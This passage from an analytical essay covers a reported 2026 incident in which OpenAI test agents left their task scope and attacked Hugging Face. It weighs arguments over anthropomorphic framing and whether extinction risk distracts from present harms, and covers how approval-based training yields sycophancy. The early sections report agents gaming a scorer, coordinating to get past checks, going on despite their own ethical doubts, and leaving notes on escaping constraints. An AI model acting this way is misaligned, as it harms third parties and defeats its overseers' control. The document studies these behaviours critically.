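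Seth's comparison with water doesn't fit this behavior, because the agents responded to a scorer that didn't exist, while water responds only to the actual slope. The comparison with a virus has the same shortcoming, since nobody can change what a virus does by giving it false information about how it will be scored.

Seth's remark about code is true in the sense that everything the agents did followed from computation. But that would have been equally true if they had behaved perfectly, so the remark doesn't help anyone predict whether agents will behave well. The remark is false if it means that the agents did as they were told. They were told to use one particular weakness in one particular program, but they attacked a company that had nothing to do with the task.

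Mitchell's line has a similar problem, although she attributes such incidents to reward hacking, which is a good explanation. Impossible tasks help explain why OpenAI's agents looked for a shortcut. But Scientific American also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope across 10 of 122 runs, even though in some of those runs they could have completed the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop this and still haven't managed it.

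Still, goals are only a rough guide to how these agents behaved. Many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something useful. They also got in each other's way. One complained on the message board that another agent had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. The logs show some impressive cooperation but also a good deal of confusion, whereas the word "civilization" suggests shared institutions and a common purpose.

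A description in strictly mechanical terms can still be wrong, though critics sometimes assume such language is the safer choice. In his essay, Newport accurately and plainly described an agent as a simple program that asks a language model for the next action, carries it out, adds the result to its next request and repeats. But he then explained the "swarm" as a way of managing long prompts, in which one such loop hands parts of its job to others. Readers objected that these were separate loops, working on separate tasks, which had found a way to communicate. Newport looked again at the METR and Redwood report and published a correction to his explanation on 1 September.

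### One sacrifice described three ways

Axios chose "Sacrifice rational" as its example of an agent's log. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent had a very large budget left, but other agents wanted it to set up a script that would send them information about the scorer, then end its run early by submitting an answer. It had already seen its flag improperly and expected to be disqualified for that. In its chain of thought, it weighed the chance it would be giving up, suggested that its own prospects were "already near zero", and favoured going ahead.

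A journalist might write, "The agent sacrificed itself for the group." Here are three more explicit versions:

- **Emotional:** The agent overcame its fear of death and gave up its life out of loyalty to its comrades.
- **Goal-directed:** The agent was trying to get passing scores for itself and others, expected to fail anyway, and agreed to end its run in a way that would help the others.
- **Mechanical:** A program sent a language model a long text that included messages from other agents, and the model generated text in favour of submitting early, after which the program would send it nothing more.

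The goal-directed version predicts that the agent would have been more reluctant if it had still had a good chance of passing. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent in roughly that position, the one that had first proposed these scripts. It set up a script, calculated that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to others, and deleted it minutes before submitting. The agents that recruited volunteers seem to have made the same assumption. They looked for agents with little budget left, and pressed one reluctant volunteer by pointing out that it had no score left to lose.

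The emotional version doesn't clearly predict any of this. A loyal comrade might be even more willing to give up a promising future, and if one agent backs out, you can always call it a coward. This version adds only the claim that somebody suffered a loss. That could matter a great deal morally if it were true, but we can't confirm it from the logs.

Suppose somebody had told the agent that the scorer never checked its methods. From the goal-directed version, you could predict that the agent would have submitted its flag and abandoned the experiment, because it would have had nothing left to find out. The mechanical version lets you predict only that different input text might lead to different output text. You could get the exact words if you had every number in the model and enough computing power, but only by running the model, which means letting the agent act and seeing what it does.

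The mechanical version is more useful for understanding how the agents could be fooled or stopped. Messages from strangers arrived in the same stream of text as everything else, and OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. That suggests a forged "go ahead" would often work. The mechanical version also makes clear that when one run stopped, the same model carried on in hundreds of others, which is unlike any human death.

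You can therefore drop the emotional version without losing any testable prediction, but you need the goal-directed version for the predictions that would have been most useful to OpenAI in early July.

### Whether "rogue" lets the company off

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy and intent is convenient for OpenAI because it lets the company "absolve themselves of any responsibility" while presenting its models as extremely powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, likewise thinks that anthropomorphism has shielded serious technical blunders from scrutiny.

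According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. The company admits that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

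OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that no human was responsible. People at OpenAI trained the model, gave it a test that included many tasks none of the company's models had solved, and failed to monitor what it did. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents.

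However, we can accept all this without denying that the agents pursued goals. The blogger Sean Goedecke asks what we would say if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face. Interns have minds and feelings, and we would still blame the company. He was answering an essay that Navaroli recommends, Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, and he found it odd that its author felt the need to argue that the company is to blame. Similarly, a dog has goals, and almost certainly feelings, but we hold its owner responsible when it bites the postman.

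The word "rogue" doesn't necessarily treat software as a person, since people also speak of rogue waves, which have no intentions. Nor does it excuse the people in charge. The "rogue trader" Nick Leeson went to prison after bringing down Barings Bank in 1995, but the inquiry also criticised the managers who had failed to supervise him. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) says that the agents it describes had "gone rogue" because they acted without the knowledge or approval of any human. In that sense the word describes a failure of control and raises the question of who should have been in control.

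Critics could accept all this and still say that the word misleads people in practice, because readers sometimes draw conclusions that a sentence doesn't entail. At least one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* went further than the evidence allows, asking on the forum LessWrong for the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". Someone who praises an agent for its virtue may well also blame agents that behave badly.

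But Olson and Khlaaf infer the effect on blame from the words themselves. Inie, Druga and colleagues found that human-like descriptions did not generally raise trust, which is some reason to be cautious about this inference. A similar experiment could test the effect on blame by telling half the participants that AI agents had gone rogue and the other half that OpenAI had lost control of software it was testing, then asking both groups who should pay for the damage.

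A writer can avoid much of the problem by naming the company. Someone who reads "OpenAI lost control of agents that were trying to cheat on a test" learns both the agents' goal and whose agents they were.

### The charge turned round

People who fear extinction from AI also object to anthropomorphism, and did so before this dispute began. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky described old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that an alien would share a human male's taste in women. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they expected a capable machine to share human motives, including the kind ones. He wrote that such an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but could find another use for your atoms.

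Yudkowsky and Pinker both say that intelligence doesn't bring human motives with it. Pinker infers that an AI needn't want to dominate anyone, and Yudkowsky that it needn't feel compassion or reluctance to do harm. Both inferences are sound, but they leave open what a particular AI will pursue, which depends on how people build and train it. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky warned his own side that they can't get from "an AI could wipe out humanity" to "it would" without saying something about its motives.

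The Hugging Face incident offers some support for his complaint. If 700 people were breaking into a company, you would expect at least one to tell the authorities. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Many of the agents generated text acknowledging that the attack was out of scope or ethically doubtful, and one rejected a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it counted as social engineering. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, so anyone who read them and relied on the agents to act on them would have misplaced their trust.

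The incident also shows that the bug-eyed monster is a limited guide to present systems. Yudkowsky wrote before there were large language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave a very human excuse for going on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents also did not behave much like conspirators against humanity. They often generated plans for getting past automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

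The charge of anthropomorphism has more force against a later step in the extinction argument, which requires AI systems to seek power on a large scale. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. This looks like small-scale instrumental convergence and didn't depend on feelings, but it served the aim of passing a test. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The attack faded after most of the agents taking part stopped running on 12 July. People carry their ambitions from one job to the next, but assuming that an AI system does so because it pursued a goal hard for a few days would mean relying on human psychology where evidence is missing.

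An aim might still outlast the agent that started with it. The agent that started the message board passed its research to another with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Platformer quotes a Reuters report that, in another case, an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. If later agents find and act on such notes, the aim can persist even if no single agent holds it throughout. Researchers can look for this without deciding whether software feels anything.

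## Does attention to extinction take attention from present harms?

Many critics of the extinction argument object less to its reasoning than to the attention it gets. Hiltzik complained in the Los Angeles Times that warnings like Coxon's distract from job losses and the environmental damage data centres do. Marcus, who thinks AI is already doing harm, wrote that a constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

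This *distraction argument* has four premises:

1. Attention is limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up a good deal of it.
3. Present harms get less attention as a result.
4. Present harms deserved that attention more.

"Attention" can mean what the public worries about, what newspapers print, what legislators vote on, or what charities and governments fund. Extinction risk might crowd out present harms in some of these areas but not others.

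In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues piece together a version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, drawing on opinion pieces and interviews. In their version, such talk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but that some distraction is possible.

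Swoboda and colleagues hold the critics to a strict standard of causal evidence. But their own suggestion, that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now, rests mostly on plausibility and one informal analysis of trends from late 2023. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

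### Whether attention to AI is fixed

The first premise is true in the sense that nobody can read everything. But the argument works only if the total attention paid to AI is fixed, so that any attention to extinction is taken from other AI topics. Someone who spends ten minutes on an article about extinction might otherwise have read about football.

In their 2023 essay in *Noema*, Richards and colleagues gave one of the few explanations of how concern about extinction might crowd out concern about present harms. They argued that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on one thing at a time. But the same habit could also draw attention to present harms. A person who becomes alarmed about extinction may start reading stories about deepfakes that she would once have skipped. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*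 takes this view, and its author thinks we should generally assume that claims of distraction are false.

Some evidence for this comes from LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about AI extinction for many years. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of its posts, found that discussion moved towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and a little further after GPT-4. The forum did not split into camps, since most authors wrote about risks of every kind. But these people think about AI a great deal and can write as many posts as they like, so their choice is easier than that of an editor who has only one front page to fill.

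### Public concern

The best test of the third premise is about what worries the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part more than once. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

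Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated various outcomes on up to three scales: how capable AI is of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

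The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the headlines' effects on those ratings. The last column is the adjusted p-value, which is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, after a correction for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

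| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
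| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, and the only one that clearly passes the usual threshold is an increase in concern about immediate harms. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, only just misses the threshold. A critic might expect such a fall, because a deepfake could seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

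The fall did not appear again in Study 3, where the effect was slightly positive. The correction matters here too, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would be likely to pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. But Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every outcome, whereas in Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen outcome of each kind. An exact repeat of Study 2 with more people would be worth running.

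People in every group in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm would mean the end of humanity.

A more basic limitation is that people in the control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines never replaced other stories. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about chatbots and teenagers, and readers who never see that story can't worry about it. The experiments were also short. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas in September 2026 extinction was on the news for weeks.

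Rating scales also let people avoid the choice that the argument is about. A respondent can give both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, legislators or funders. Their article singles out bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical problems as immediate harms, so it is only indirect evidence about concern for people who trust chatbots too much or become attached to them.

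The article's title is therefore a bit stronger than its evidence. Hoes put the finding more carefully in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Freire and colleagues similarly think the finding counts against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes doesn't seem to favour the extinction side, since she called its fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper.

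Opinion polls can make the public seem much more worried about extinction than it is. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of respondents saw AI as a threat to humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters from July 2023, in which 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be a global priority. (About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a survey the next year.) But agreeing with a statement takes a few seconds, and neither poll asked what people would give up for this priority. Most people seem to accept that AI might be a threat to humanity without thinking about it often, which is a problem for the second premise.

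### News coverage

Extinction does not seem to have taken over news coverage of AI harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 16,312 articles that mention some harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth in coverage among the six kinds of harm it compares, below "cognitive risks", a group that includes over-reliance and effects on mental health. Worries about trust and attachment therefore got more coverage than extinction did. The ranking is only approximate, because the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the harms and left out six other kinds that the model didn't identify well enough.

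*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) gives percentages for six countries over the same period. In the United States, 37% of articles covered social, economic or environmental harms and 31% covered malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Only 20% covered the safety and failures of AI systems themselves. Most stories about loss of control would probably fall in this group, but it also includes ordinary malfunctions. The full set of American percentages adds up to well over 100 because one article can cover several harms, such as extinction and deepfakes.

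So extinction did not dominate coverage of AI in those years. But the counts can't show whether present harms would have had even more coverage if extinction had had none, and they end almost two years before Coxon's posts. Hiltzik was exaggerating for effect when he wrote in September 2026 that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the story, but the 2024 figures can't show by how much.

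News about AI can also become more alarming without becoming more informative about any particular harm. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that warning language made up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they meant. A reader could take such a phrase to mean extinction, a present harm such as a biased hiring program, or no specific harm.

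Ball objects to whom journalists treat as experts. He says they too readily believe people in the industry, whether those people promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Counting articles would not reveal this, because a newspaper could publish plenty of stories about chatbots and teenagers and still quote mostly executives in them. If Ball is right, talk of extinction may reduce critics' influence more than it reduces coverage of the issues they raise.

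Search data are better for studying change over time. The late-2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite used Google searches from January 2022 onwards, which covers the burst of extinction news in spring 2023. Search interest in prominent critics, such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and in organisations that share their concerns generally held steady or rose during and after the burst. A statistical model in the same analysis linked a rise in searches about extinction with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but with fewer about copyright. Both effects were modest, and most of the others were too small to distinguish from zero.

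That analysis covers less than a year after the burst, and its model assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the extinction side, called each strand of the evidence weak on its own.

A present harm can quickly attract attention, even after more than two years of warnings about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 with the news about Adam Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose with them.

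### Legislation

Politicians kept addressing present harms in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed a bill focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. He would presumably have signed it if extinction had been his main concern.

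Swoboda and colleagues rely on these examples, but two governments are a small sample, and the laws that passed don't show what would have passed otherwise. Even the bill that Newsom vetoed took up some of the legislature's time.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle the harms AI was already causing. That is a reasonable excuse for one summit, since extinction would affect every country at once. It would be less reasonable if every new body used it and the existing ones did little about present harms.

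The way "AI safety" is defined could also draw attention away from present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which the term officially means preventing catastrophes from future systems. Research on present harms would then automatically become a lower priority, and people who understood those harms would be left out of government discussions about safety. The thought experiment doesn't show that anyone has been excluded, but it describes a loss of influence that wouldn't show up in an opinion poll. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, also examine how competing accounts of AI risk shape government decisions. Freire and colleagues cite work by Domínguez Hernández and others, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

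The autumn of 2026 is a harder test, because extinction was far more prominent in politics than it had been in 2023. Hiltzik wrote that politicians were rushing to propose laws to rein in AI research. Talk of extinction didn't stop eight states from suing OpenAI over harm to users in October, five weeks after Coxon's posts. But such lawsuits take months to prepare, so if talk of extinction is drawing prosecutors' time away from chatbot cases, the effect may not be visible until 2027.

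### Money

The late-2023 analysis also looked at grants from two large American foundations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the burst of extinction news, it gave the same group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also raised its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another organisation concerned with present harms. The MacArthur Foundation increased its support for a third, AI for the People. That November, ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million on such work.

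These grants count against the idea that attention to extinction had already taken money from work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of the decisions may have come before the burst of attention. Foundations that care about civil rights are also the least likely to change their minds because of a one-sentence statement about extinction. It would be better to look for distraction among funders without a firm view, such as government research agencies or wealthy donors new to the subject.

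A field's budget can also grow while its share of total spending falls. Suppose spending on present harms grows from $50 million to $100 million while spending on extinction grows from $50 million to $300 million. The share going to present harms drops from half to a quarter. Whether that counts as a loss depends on where the extra money for extinction would otherwise have gone. If it would have gone to malaria nets, work on present AI harms has lost no funding.

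### Whether present harms deserve the attention more

Even if talk of extinction did draw attention away from present harms, that would be bad only if present harms deserved the attention more. The philosopher Huw Price addresses the premise that they do in his reply to a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) starts from the safety management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against launching, but their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management was aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000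 launches, while its own engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to the most risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. Airlines have about one serious accident in every ten million flights. By that standard, you would have to be confident that extinction from AI is extremely unlikely, not just unlikely, to set it aside. Someone who only wants to monitor the danger has much less to prove. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors had nothing like the expertise needed to dismiss the concern, and calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

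One objection is that a rule like this would forbid almost anything, if somebody could imagine a terrible enough disaster. Richards and colleagues raised a similar worry when they compared the extinction argument to Pascal's wager. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This isn't fully convincing, because critics say those probabilities are guesses, and a high guess isn't better evidence than a low one. But the rule still works without a reliable estimate, because people who don't know the probability can't be confident that it is below one in ten million.

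Price's reply shows that extinction deserves some attention, but not how much. Somebody should be working on it, just as somebody should be tracking asteroids, but that doesn't settle how much coverage newspapers should give it. He also doesn't show that talk of extinction takes no attention from present harms. He sees no reason to choose between the two, since any sensible regulation would have to deal with both, and decisions about AI now will limit later ones. Richards and colleagues, who did not oppose research on extinction, would probably accept much of this.

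Expert surveys don't clearly support either side on this premise. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks and chose the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and the centralisation of power second, with 24%. "Dangerous capabilities" got 22%. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth, and only twentieth when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that extinction isn't their main worry either. But the first survey's five-year period favours risks that are already happening, and someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s could reasonably leave extinction out of her three.

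Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the risk will want extinction to take attention away from other things, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will object even if it only takes attention from trivial things. The two could agree on what extinction had taken attention from and still disagree about whether it was a distraction. The distraction argument therefore depends on how likely extinction is, though it can look like a way for critics to avoid debating that question.

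### Whether companies profit from fear

Some critics suspect that the distraction is deliberate. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) raises the possibility that the dramatic talk has more to do with supporting the stock market than with AI's practical uses. The *Nature* editorial claims that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Ball argues that the industry flatters its developers by presenting AI as dangerous because it is the work of special geniuses.

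These critics don't have to accuse anyone of lying, because a company can profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold. Ball thinks the companies have come to believe their own myth. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he means what he says, but his posts may still have helped Anthropic.

It is much less clear that fear has attracted investment. In 2023, the year of the extinction statement, investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the previous year's total. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success impressed investors and also led to the fear. Hoes and Gilardi's results give the critics a little support, since people who read extinction headlines came away thinking AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. But investors want to know whether AI can do useful work such as accounting, and believing that it might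 kill everyone doesn't answer that question.

Companies with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy companies, have usually told the public there was nothing to worry about. Some evidence suggests that AI companies have done the same. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning the authorities about the risks of its technology. If that allegation is true, the company was not trying to spread fear at the time. Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, citing the burden it could place on AI companies. Talk of extinction had led to a bill that might have cost these companies money, which makes it less likely that such talk was a marketing campaign.

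The latest evidence fits either account. Hiltzik writes that Reuters and the Financial Times reported in late September 2026 on a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, in which the company warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". A cynic might read the warning as a boast about how powerful the product is. It could also be a routine disclosure, since companies list possible risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later complaints by investors. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning included even if its marketing staff objected.

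*What Is AI Safety?* describes a more believable version of the charge, called "safety-washing". If safety means only preventing future catastrophes, a developer can talk about it constantly while resisting rules that would affect the products it sells today. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy, because frightened voters tend to want more regulation now. They also doubt that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.

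One embarrassing product doesn't tell us much about a whole industry, and neither side has checked what companies say to legislators in private, which is the most relevant evidence. Researchers could compare how hard each company lobbies against rules on chatbots for children with how hard it lobbies against rules on catastrophic risk. A company that welcomed rules on catastrophic risk but fought rules on chatbots for children would fit the charge well.

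Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* observed that many left-leaning critics had reflexively dismissed Coxon's warning as an attempt to scare people. Its author shares some of their suspicion but thinks this response fits too easily with what they already assume. A motive to scare people is a reason to check a warning carefully, but it can't show that the warning is false.

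### Whether present harms make a better alarm

Some people who worry about extinction think that warning about it is a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups and take the danger of extinction seriously, argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to produce a mass movement. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to care about something with no connection to their own lives. They admit that they borrowed these explanations from other subjects and have not tested them on AI.

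A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The aim was to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

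The results for harms from human-like chatbots were mixed. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the worst that could happen, which helps explain why messages about children worked. Messages about mental health did poorly, largely because of one about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Parents worried about their children may be easier to mobilise than people who might develop delusions themselves.

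A forced choice is useful here because, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, it doesn't let people give everything the top rating. But it only ranks the messages against each other, so extinction could come last even if every message worried people a great deal. Nobody in the test signed a petition, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate the result in their summary, which says that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, although it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The survey took place almost a year before Coxon's posts, so a new one might give different results.

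If campaigners lead with jobs and children, this may not help to prevent extinction, though Trippenbach and colleagues hope it will. Outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and governments could later use the same rules and inspectors for more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment", though they offer the comparison as a guide and not a prediction.

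They also describe two ways the plan could fail. Governments might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators new ability to inspect AI systems. Character.AI's decision to keep under-18s out of open-ended chats may have protected some teenagers, but it did nothing to stop an agent from breaking into another company's servers. Companies might also oppose the campaign by calling it a moral panic.

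Trippenbach and colleagues don't discuss another risk. If the organisers of a campaign about children are mainly worried about extinction, people could come to see the children as a pretext and stop trusting the campaign. The organisers can avoid this by saying openly that they care about both, but then they have to mention extinction after all.

Attention to present harms could distract from extinction risk. A legislator who has just voted for parental controls on chatbots can tell voters that she has dealt with AI, and many will believe her. People who fear extinction have as much reason to worry about this as their critics have to worry that extinction distracts from present harms, though their evidence is currently no better.

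## Causes the two concerns share

The argument over attention would matter less if the two concerns had the same causes, because work on one would then help with the other. People have suggested three links. Companies train chatbots to win approval, which may be an early form of the problem that could make later systems dangerous. People who trust or love an AI system may be unwilling to correct it or switch it off. And the harms AI does now may add up, over decades, to an existential catastrophe. The evidence for the first link is good but limited, while the other two are much more conjectural.

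### How training for approval produces flattery

After a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, its developers train it further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal responses. Then the model generates responses to prompts, the company scores them, and further training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a response is correct, is safe and appeals to users.

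Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan for a restaurant that will obviously lose money. A candid response might score 8 out of 10 for quality but only 4 for approval, because it disappoints him. A flattering one might score 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid response scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If approval counts for half, the flattering one scores higher, by 7 to 6, as it does whenever approval counts for more than 37.5%. A model trained on many thousands of such comparisons will tend to flatter people, even if nobody asks for this and the model has no wish to please.

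People can't rate every response, so companies often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people would prefer. Its predictions then serve as a reward signal, which includes any bias towards agreement that the model learned from the ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The model still sometimes preferred responses that were more likely to distort users' beliefs or make decisions for them. Most ratings also record only how someone felt at the time, so they would miss any gratitude the would-be restaurateur felt for the candid answer a year later.

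All this assumes that people approve of flattery, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that they do. In one experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. People whose side it took rated its responses more highly, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends.

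The "dependence" in the title refers only to this stated intention to come back. The experiments also had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from people who lost confidence when the chatbot disapproved of them. But this comparison is the relevant one for training, because if people prefer the flattering response to the critical one, a system that learns from their ratings will learn to flatter.

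Cheng and colleagues also measured how common flattery already was in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a poster who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's response described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

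### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

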